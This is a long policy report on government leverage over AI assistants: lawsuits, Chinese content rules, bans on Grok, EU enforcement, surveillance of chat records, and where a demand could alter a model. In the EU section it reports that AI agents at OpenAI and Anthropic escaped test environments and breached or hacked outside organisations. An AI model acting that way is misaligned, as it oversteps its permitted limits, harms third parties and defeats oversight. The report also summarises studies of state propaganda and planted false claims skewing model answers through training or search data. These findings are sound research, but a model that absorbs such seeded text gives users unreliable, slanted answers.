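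Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's petition refers to the case of a teenage boy whose parents say he died after ChatGPT told him that a combination of drugs was safe. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for young users. A court can examine what the company said about safety, what the assistant told the boy and whether the advice was wrong, but it could not settle the ranking of presidents in that way.

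Ordinary enforcement can also change what an assistant says. If the states win, ChatGPT will presumably have to answer some questions about drugs or suicide differently. But the states object to those answers because they can injure people, regardless of any political opinion they express. Similarly, in Massachusetts, a lender agreed in the same week as the Missouri letters to pay $2.5 million and to test and modify the AI models it used to assess student loans, according to *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025).

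A lawsuit can still give officials a lot of leverage. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, wants up to $10,000 for each violation, so 100,000 violations could cost $1 billion. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety. OpenAI might settle a case it could win, or make ChatGPT refuse harmless health questions to be safe, or both. By May, some chatbot companies had already changed their policies to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

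Politics may have played a part too. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes, and OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". But New York and California are leading a separate investigation of how ChatGPT affects children and other vulnerable users. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards, and ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists xAI among the recipients. That letter was also an informal demand, but unlike Bailey's, it concerned injuries and went to companies across the industry.

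### Telling an inquiry from a threat

An assessor can compare official demands by asking four questions.

| Demand | Does it name a viewpoint? | Does the cited law fit? | Is the remedy a change of speech? | Was it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri letters | Yes, the low ranking of Trump | Poorly, without a specific false claim | Not openly, but the complaint was about an answer | Yes |
| Markey's letters | Yes, he defends the existing answers | He cites no power over the companies | No, he asks them to resist a change | Yes |
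| FTC proposal | Its main example does | Well for specific claims, poorly for implied promises | Either disclosure or different training | Yes |
| October 2026 lawsuits | No, they concern injuries | Well, if OpenAI misled people about safety | Partly, for dangerous answers | Yes, in court |

The first two questions matter most. If an official objects to an opinion and cites a law that doesn't fit, the inquiry itself is probably the punishment. The third is less decisive because a good safety case may also require different answers. It also helps to imagine the same demand with the politics reversed, since an official who would have ignored a chatbot that ranked Joe Biden last is not protecting consumers.

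All four cases were public, so publicity doesn't distinguish them. Bailey issued a press release, which may have added to the pressure. But an assessor working from public documents will find only the demands that somebody chose to reveal. The assessor should therefore ask the provider for a list of officials who have complained about particular answers, with the date of each complaint and any change that followed.

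## Pressure from foreign governments

Companies that provide AI assistants face demands from US state attorneys general and also from authorities in places such as Indonesia, Turkey and the European Union. A government's leverage depends largely on whether the company is based in its country. A company with its owners, staff and customers in one country can't easily leave to avoid that government's demands. A foreign company can withdraw from the market, so it usually risks only its revenue and investments there.

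### Providers under their own state's control

China has unusually detailed rules for public chatbots. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect that August and apply to services for the mainland public, but not to models that companies or universities only use internally. In AGORA's translation, the measures require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibit their assistants from producing content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The same article includes duties concerning discrimination, privacy and intellectual property that many democracies also impose.

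A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by retraining it, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also restrict and report users who use its assistant to break the law. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithms work. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service.

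Chinese regulators also check many assistants before release. A draft of the rules required this for every service offered to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version covers services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which would probably include a chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people. The provider carries out a security assessment and files documents showing how it complies. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* calls this registration the most important tool for enforcing the rules. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of the services that have filed (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2025), so an assessor can check whether a company is listed.

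A national standard in force since November 2025 describes what a provider should be able to show. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives these thresholds:

- **Training data.** The provider may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy".
- **Keywords.** It keeps a list of at least 10,000 terms for finding risky content and updates the list every week.
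- **Answers.** It tests the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must pass.
- **Refusals.** It keeps at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer.

The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes. To pass, a company therefore has to train a model that discusses these subjects acceptably, rather than one that refuses to discuss politics.

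The regulator may demand more in practice. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier reports that it expected 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for the model to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. But CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. Some of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

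Published rules already establish that public Chinese assistants are under government pressure, so an assessor doesn't need evidence of secret instructions. The assessor still has to measure how the assistant behaves.

Russia relies more on ownership and general speech law. The state owns a majority of Sberbank, which makes the assistant GigaChat. Russian law also punishes some of what an assistant might otherwise say. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model, notes that Russia's 2023 restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" effectively criminalise public disagreement with the state's position on gay rights. Ball and Hackemann list Russia with Belarus, Iran, Vietnam and Thailand as countries where researchers have reported state intervention in AI models or attempts to build politically aligned ones. They describe no specific order to a Russian company, so the evidence is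 much weaker than for China.

### Blocking an assistant

A government with no power over a company's headquarters can still order local networks to block the company's product. News reports often overstate how complete these blocks are.

In July 2025 Grok insulted President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that a Turkish court had blocked some of Grok's content. The order covered 50 posts, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Turkey also issued a wider ban on Grok but never carried it out.

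A later order targeted Grok's account on X. IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* described the order as a block, but Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* found that X had not yet enforced it and people in Turkey could still see the account. The order didn't affect the chatbot built into X. So none of these orders is known to have cut Turkish users off from the assistant.

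xAI did reverse the change to Grok's filters that had caused the trouble. But Grok had also been praising Hitler at the time, which gave the company reason enough to act without a Turkish court.

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to ban access to Grok, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines soon followed. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that although all three countries are religious, their governments acted on grounds of digital safety and individual rights. It adds that they offered to restore access once the company complied.

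People could get around the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia with a virtual private network or a change to their internet settings, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). The blocks still seem to have put pressure on X, since it agreed to new safety measures within weeks. Malaysia restored access in late January. Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would do so "conditionally", after X promised to obey the country's laws, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). An Indonesian official called X's written commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", in a statement quoted by APSN (2026). The government can therefore threaten another block if it is dissatisfied.

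### The EU's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or take it off the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, with revenue of roughly $50 billion in 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, but losing the EU market could be worse.

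OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. In the summer, AI agents at both companies got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

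The Commission's legal case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Commission objects to either assistant's political answers.

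If the European Commission tries to fine AI companies, it has to give each one its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine. Unlike a government making a private threat, the Commission has to name the rule it believes the company broke and defend its reasoning before judges it doesn't control.

To be protected from government pressure, a company needs to know what it is accused of and be able to challenge the accusation in a court that is willing to rule against the government. Published rules are not enough, since China publishes its rules too. A court order may not be enough either. The court that issued the Turkish order against Grok's account had not been publicly named when Bianet reported the order.

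Critics of the EU, including senior US officials, accuse it of using technology law to control speech and punish American companies. The security breaches are a good reason to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, wherever they are based. But an EU official can also invoke a published legal power informally. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and reminded him of the platform's duties under EU law. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president.

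The AI Act leaves some room for similar pressure on assistants. Its code of practice asks makers of the most capable models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation". A politically motivated regulator might apply that phrase to answers about migration that it disliked.

### Staff, data and buildings

A government can also threaten a company's local employees. In the best-known example, from September 2021, Apple and Google removed from their app stores a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia. Unlike a fine, this threat doesn't weaken as the company gets richer. A provider can avoid it by having no employees in the country, though some governments require a local representative.

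Data-location rules require a company to store information about a country's residents on servers in that country. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for refusing to do this. A government may reasonably want its own privacy law to protect its citizens' data, but local storage also makes it easier for its police to obtain users' conversations. A company that has built local servers also has more to lose in a dispute with the government.

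Privacy regulators can affect training too. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). X complied with a request alone, though it knew that the regulator could also impose large fines.

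Governments can also withhold approval for data centres. In 2022, Meta dropped plans for a huge one in the Dutch town of Zeewolde after the senate pressed the government to hold up the project. That dispute was about land and energy, not what Meta published. A provider can usually build a proposed data centre elsewhere, but it can't move a finished one.

### Influence without contacting the provider

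A government can influence an assistant by filling the web with text that ends up in training data or search results. This isn't leverage, because nobody asks the company for anything, but users may see the same slanted answers that pressure on the company could produce.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. The researchers searched the Chinese part of a large open training dataset for passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state, and found matches in 3.1 million documents. These made up only 1.64 percent of the total, but up to 24 percent of the documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions. Just 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still leave most of the copies in the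 dataset.

The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of the time it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a smaller effect. The experiment makes a causal effect plausible, but it can't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT, because articles concentrated at the end of training may matter much more than the same articles scattered through a huge dataset.

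The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues report that human raters judged answers in Chinese to be more favourable to China than answers to the same questions in English in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China for other reasons, and the researchers accept that no single study is decisive. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

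State media make up a much larger share of AI training data in some languages than in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) collected 118 million state-media articles from widely used training data. Such articles made up 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but 7.8 percent of Belarusian and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in the data. These figures include independent public broadcasters. In English, though, outlets under government editorial control supplied 93 percent of state-media pages by 2025, up from 39 percent in 2013. Part of the rise probably came from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect training data. When a broadcaster does this to protect its work, it also increases the government-controlled share of the remaining state-media pages.

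The language a model is developed for is a poor guide to its politics. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models fine-tuned from the same base for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the model for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the model for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

Search results give governments a faster way to influence answers, because new text can affect them without retraining. Li and colleagues asked four older models about 251 disputed territories and gave them state-media articles to draw on. Articles from one country, especially those in English, moved the answers towards that country's claims. Agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy, fell in 8 of 16 tests and rose in 2. Mixing articles from all the rival countries made answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate.

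Studies disagree about how well deliberately planting false claims for chatbots to repeat works. Much of the debate concerns the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that repost Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers.

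A test the following month found support for false claims much less often. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all the citations came in response to obscure questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

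*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) looked at Russian state sources more broadly. Across 300 queries in five languages, 18 percent of answers cited one, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Neutral questions produced such citations 11 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. A citation doesn't mean the assistant agreed with the source.

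These results suggest that planted text works mainly on obscure subjects. The 416-answer study attributes its findings to gaps in reliable coverage rather than deliberate manipulation, but a propagandist can create such a gap by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover. The study was also small, and providers have since replaced the models it tested.

Developers can filter out state propaganda, as the makers of TildeOpen did with Russian text. But somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda, and governments may want to make that decision too. Many of the Russian outlets that chatbots cited are under EU sanctions, and Maristany de las Casas wants the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to assistants. If the Commission required providers to exclude those outlets, it would directly control part of the answers, although for a defensible reason.

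### When a change crosses borders

A foreign government's demand is likely to affect only users in that country if the provider can meet it with a filter based on the user's location. If the provider changes the shared model instead, the demand affects users everywhere, as the terms of government contracts can.

In January 2026, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also said it would block the creation of similar images, but only in places where they were illegal. Few people would defend the editing feature, so X lost little by removing it everywhere. A worldwide ban on insulting Erdogan would annoy far more users, so a provider has good reason to limit the ban to Turkey.

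The provider's home government may also object to changes that a foreign government demands. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned large American technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws could violate US law. That makes it safer for them to filter an assistant's answers only in the country concerned than to change the assistant worldwide.

Influence through training data depends more on the user's language than on their country. A Chinese speaker in Toronto can get the same slanted answer as one in Singapore. Waight and colleagues found that extra training on Chinese articles also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. English speakers in free countries can also encounter a reluctance to criticise repressive governments. The Oversight Board found this reluctance using test requests from a user in Australia,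 according to the Associated Press's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026).

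## Secret orders and access to conversations

A government can often get records of what people tell an AI assistant without threatening the provider, because the law already lets officials demand them. Officials can often add a gag order, a legal ban on revealing the demand, so outsiders may never learn about it.

### Why investigators want chat records

A search engine may record that someone looked up a drug, while an assistant may also record why they wanted it and what they decided to do. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) points out that an assistant is more useful the more it remembers, but that its provider then holds a fuller log of the user's life. Prosecutors in an arson case over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether you are at fault if your cigarettes start a fire, according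 to *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Encryption protects conversations with AI assistants less well than messages between people. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging app Signal in October 2026, Signal could hand over only the dates when an account was created and last connected, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An ordinary assistant needs readable text to produce an answer, so the provider's servers have to handle messages in that form. The provider's main protection against later demands is to delete the text.

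An agent with access to a user's email gives investigators more data to request. Its logs may include messages from people who have never used the assistant, and the provider may hold a token, a digital key that lets the agent into the mailbox. A warrant for the user's stored data could cover emails the agent has already copied. It is less clear that officials could make the provider use the token to fetch new ones, though they could usually serve a warrant on the email company instead.

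### What each legal power allows

| Power | Who approves it | What it can compel | Secrecy | How a provider can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury | Account details, such as names and payment records | A court can add a gag order | In court |
| US search warrant | A judge, if there is probable cause | Conversations and files | A court can add a gag order | In court |
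| US national security letter | A senior FBI official | Account and transaction records, but not conversations | The FBI can impose a gag, which the provider can make it defend in court | In court |
| US Section 702 directive | The attorney general and intelligence director, under a programme that a secret court approves yearly | Communications of foreigners abroad | Yes | In the secret court |
| UK technical capability notice | A minister and a judicial commissioner | The technical ability to carry out warrants, including removing the company's own encryption | Yes, unless the minister permits disclosure | Ministerial review or a specialist tribunal |
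| China's National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies | Support, assistance and cooperation | Yes | Complaints to the authorities, with no independent court review beforehand |

Pfefferkorn argues that a 1986 US law, the Stored Communications Act, requires a warrant for both a user's prompts and the assistant's replies. Federal investigators seem to accept this, since they have obtained warrants for data from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI (2026) tells US police that it will release conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. xAI's policy is looser because it lists a subpoena among the documents it may accept.

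Users may have constitutional protection too. US courts long held that people lose their privacy rights in information they voluntarily give a company. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they get a phone user's location data from Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The same reasoning should help chatbot users, since the worries they share are at least as private as their location. But the case concerned location data, and no court had issued a binding ruling on chat histories by May.

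The Supreme Court also left open whether the warrant in that case was valid, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. It was a "reverse" warrant, in which investigators start with a piece of data and ask a company whose it is. Federal investigators used a similar method with OpenAI in September 2025. They knew a child exploitation suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about two ChatGPT prompts. One was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant required OpenAI to identify the user who had typed it.

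This search was narrow and very well justified, but Pfefferkorn warns that a company able to find one account this way can probably list every account that entered a particular prompt. A government could then ask who had requested help with a protest leaflet. Reverse warrants for location data grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply. An AI provider could similarly change how it stores conversations.

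### Intelligence orders

For most users of American assistants, the most important US power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because it covers foreigners outside the United States. Agencies choose targets by phone number or email address and don't need a court order for each one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before. The report doesn't show how many of them used an AI assistant.

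Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The secret court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they run out. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress renews the law, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

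The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and officials warn that a gap could lead to deaths. Critics object mainly to the FBI searching the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant. In mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. The warrant requirement that critics want would protect only Americans, not ChatGPT users in countries such as Germany or India.

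A provider can win a challenge in the secret court. emptywheel (2023) describes a redacted ruling that Section 702 did not cover one of a company's services, though it did cover others. Congress widened the law's definition of a provider in 2024, so the same argument might fail now.

China's law is much harder to assess. It requires organisations to support intelligence work and keep it secret, though scholars disagree about how far that general duty goes. Unlike American companies, Chinese ones don't publish court challenges that would show how agencies use the law, so the lack of known demands is almost no evidence that agencies make none. According to its 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China. A business that runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own servers avoids sending its data to the company.

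### How many demands providers report

| Provider and period | Requests for account data | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total for the first half of 2026 was more than eleven times its total eighteen months earlier, though still tiny for a service with over a billion users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no disclosure rate for the latest period, but in the second half of 2025 the company supplied data for 62 of 75 requests for conversations and 146 of 224 requests for account details. OpenAI doesn't explain why it supplied no data for the rest. It may have refused, the paperwork may have been faulty, or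 it may have had no data to give.

Anthropic supplied data in response to both requests for conversations and 7 of the 20 requests for account details. In late July 2026, its transparency hub had figures for banned accounts up to June, but its newest report on government requests only covered the period up to December 2025. Google has traditionally combined demands for all its services, so its totals don't show how many concern Gemini.

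These counts leave out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad bands. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The true number could be zero or nearly as large as the 309 ordinary requests OpenAI received in that period. But the upper limit is evidence against mass collection from OpenAI through these orders. Anthropic uses a narrower band, 0 to 99, but publishes it after a one-year delay, and its latest figure covers 2024.

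The reports also omit private lawsuits. In early December 2026, a US judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Police can also obtain conversations without going through the provider. In one vandalism case, a suspect gave officers the passcode to a phone, where they found incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

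### Whether a secret order could change an assistant

An order could go beyond existing records and require the provider to keep data it would normally delete, or to add a hidden instruction for one suspect's account. A more extreme order could require it to retrain the model that everyone uses.

In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, a requirement that lasted until September. This was a public order in a private lawsuit, so OpenAI could tell its users about it and object openly.

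The best-known American dispute over whether the government can force a company to write software ended without settling the question. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI couldn't unlock an attacker's iPhone. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. The Supreme Court had used that law in 1977 to make a telephone company help police record the numbers a suspect dialled.

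Apple replied that Congress had never given courts this power, that the work would be a heavy burden, and that forcing it to write code would violate its right to free speech. The FBI then paid an outside company to open the phone and dropped the case. A judge in New York had refused to make Apple unlock another iPhone. Neither judge's decision binds other courts.

Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. An AI provider might need only a few minutes to add a hidden instruction to one user's account, so it would have a weaker argument about burden, though it might have a stronger one about harm to the service. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI couldn't make a company turn a car's emergency communication system into a listening device, because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working normally for the driver. An AI provider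 could arguably make the same objection to an order to have its assistant steer a suspect into incriminating answers, but not to an order to quietly copy the suspect's conversations to the police, because the assistant would still work normally.

Section 702 is more worrying because any dispute would take place in secret. A directive can require "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect the target's communications. That phrase might cover a small technical change, such as copying messages as they arrive. It is much harder to read as covering a change to what the assistant says, because the assistance must be for collecting information. No public ruling addresses either kind of change to an AI assistant.

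British law is clearer about compelled technical work. A technical capability notice can require a company to build or maintain the ability to carry out warrants, though officials still need a warrant to get anyone's data. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice requiring access to encrypted cloud backups that Apple couldn't read. Apple stopped offering that encryption to new British users in February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

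The US government objected, partly because the demand reportedly covered users worldwide. In August the US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop it, but by October newspapers had reported a new notice limited to British users. The episode shows that Britain is willing to use this power on a foreign company's security features. It is still unclear how far a notice can reach outside Britain, or whether one can require changes to an AI model. The law defines telecommunications services so broadly that it probably covers AI assistants.

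These American and British powers exist to gather information, so none of them gives an obvious basis for a secret order to slant the political answers an assistant gives everyone. But a secret court can accept a surprising reading of a law when nobody outside can argue against it. For years the US surveillance court let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls under a law about "relevant" business records. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, and two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed it.

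### How secret demands become public

Court files eventually reveal some demands. The Sherlock Holmes warrant is known because the investigators' affidavit became public. The warrant for a suspect's Grok conversations was still sealed in March 2026, though its existence was known. Yahoo fought a surveillance directive in 2008, but the public did not learn until 2014 that the government had threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day.

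Criminal cases underrepresent intelligence surveillance because agencies rarely need to use what they collect in court. In 2025, the government notified defendants in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain foreign-intelligence surveillance. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users of demands for their data, except in emergencies or when a gag applies, and OpenAI says it will notify them once the gag expires.

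The British notice to Apple became public through a leak to *The Washington Post*. The Home Office still tried to keep the whole case secret, but the tribunal ruled that the public could know its basic details. Users could also see that Apple had withdrawn a feature, but they would have no such sign if a provider secretly kept more data.

Some companies have tried to get around gags with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement. In its report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received a national security letter or a foreign-intelligence order. Reddit left that sentence out of its next report, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment.

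When a company removes its warrant canary, a statement that it has received no secret orders, readers can't tell who sent an order, what it demanded or whether the company complied. Lawyers may also remove the statement out of caution, and it works only once, because the company can't honestly restore it after a first order. The latest full reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no canary and give only ranges of requests that start at zero. A narrower statement could be more useful, such as one that no government has secretly required a change to the model. American courts haven't settled whether the government could force a company to keep publishing such a statement after it became false.

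## Where a demand can take effect inside an assistant

A government's demand, public or secret, changes an assistant only when someone at the provider changes some part of it. Suppose officials want an assistant to stop helping dock workers organise a strike. The provider could comply by changing any of at least eight parts. The choice of part affects how many employees would know, whether users could notice and which records an assessor should ask for.

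### Following one demand through the system

The provider could remove reports about strikes from the text its next model learns from. Ball and Hackemann call changes at this stage fundamental, because a model can't reproduce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. A keyword list can remove particular facts, and a trained classifier can remove a whole viewpoint. But training that model takes enormous computing power and probably months, so the strike would be over before it was ready.

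The provider could more cheaply fine-tune its finished model to decline questions about organising strikes. The refusals would last until someone trained them away or users found a way around them. Large providers train their models to follow written rules of behaviour, which can leave a public record. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of the company's rules, and anyone there can propose changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the latest update, dated 18 August 2026.

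An assistant can break its published rules without having been secretly changed. OpenAI's rules may describe behavior up to three months before its models adopt it, and training sometimes accidentally teaches a model to behave differently from the rules.

The quickest way to change an assistant's answers is to add a sentence to the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that a provider can do this instantly and without retraining the model. Businesses that build products on a model may not know that such instructions exist, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI has promised never to use them to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but an assessor would have to see the instructions to verify this.

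The provider could also filter the questions or the answers. Ball and Hackemann describe how *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

If the assistant searches the web, the provider could exclude the dockers' union website. The choice of sources can also slant answers even if nobody orders it. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what its maker or Musk had said. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the official system prompt contained no instruction to do this, though the searches appeared in the reasoning shown to users. The absence of such an instruction from a system prompt is therefore weak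 evidence that nothing is steering the answers.

The provider could close the union's account without changing the assistant's answers. Providers already give different customers different access for good reasons. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, records two access tiers added in August 2026 for approved cybersecurity defenders. People who lose access will notice, as Fable's users did within hours of the June export order.

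The provider could also keep the strikers' conversations for the police and change nothing else. Testing the assistant's answers cannot reveal this, so an assessor has to examine how long the provider keeps data and who has opened it.

An agent might write a strike leaflet but fail to email it. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of a computer. One agent used Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by its Chinese developer, Moonshot. When a researcher asked about a Hong Kong court's 20-year sentence for the media owner Jimmy Lai, the agent gathered the facts and began an answer, which broke off with "An unknown error occurred". A question about research on DeepSeek's censorship ended the same way. The error message gave the agent's owner no reason for the failure. Shapira and colleagues blame Moonshot's service, but they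 have no evidence of a specific government order.

The table compares the eight places. D marks an entry that a published source documents, and E marks a reasoned estimate.

| Part of the assistant | Time to change it | Staff who would know | What outsiders can see | Trace | How precisely it can target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months (E) | Dozens (E) | A summary, where the law requires one (D) | Dataset versions, filtering code (E) | Particular facts or whole viewpoints (D) |
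| Fine-tuning and behaviour rules | Days to months (E) | Dozens for OpenAI's public rules (D), 5–30 for a training run (E) | The rules, if published (D) | Dated rules (D), training and test records (E) | A topic or viewpoint, with side effects (E) |
| System prompt | Minutes (D) | 1–10 (E) | The text, if published or leaked (D) | Edit history (D) | A named person or topic, though effects can spread (D) |
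| Input and output filters | Minutes for a word list (E), about three weeks for Anthropic's classifier in June (D) | 3–20 (E) | Sudden refusals or broken-off answers (D) | Word lists, classifier versions, counts of blocked messages (E) | A word, topic or country (E) |
| Search sources | Minutes to days (E) | 2–10 (E) | Cited links, sometimes the reasoning (D) | Source lists, search logs (E) | One website (E) |
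| Access rules | Hours (D) | 5–50 (E) | Lost access (D) | Account lists (E), public changelogs (D) | A country, customer or approved group (D) |
| Logging | Minutes to days (E) | 2–10 (E) | Nothing in the answers (E) | Retention settings, records of who opened data (E) | One account or prompt (D) |
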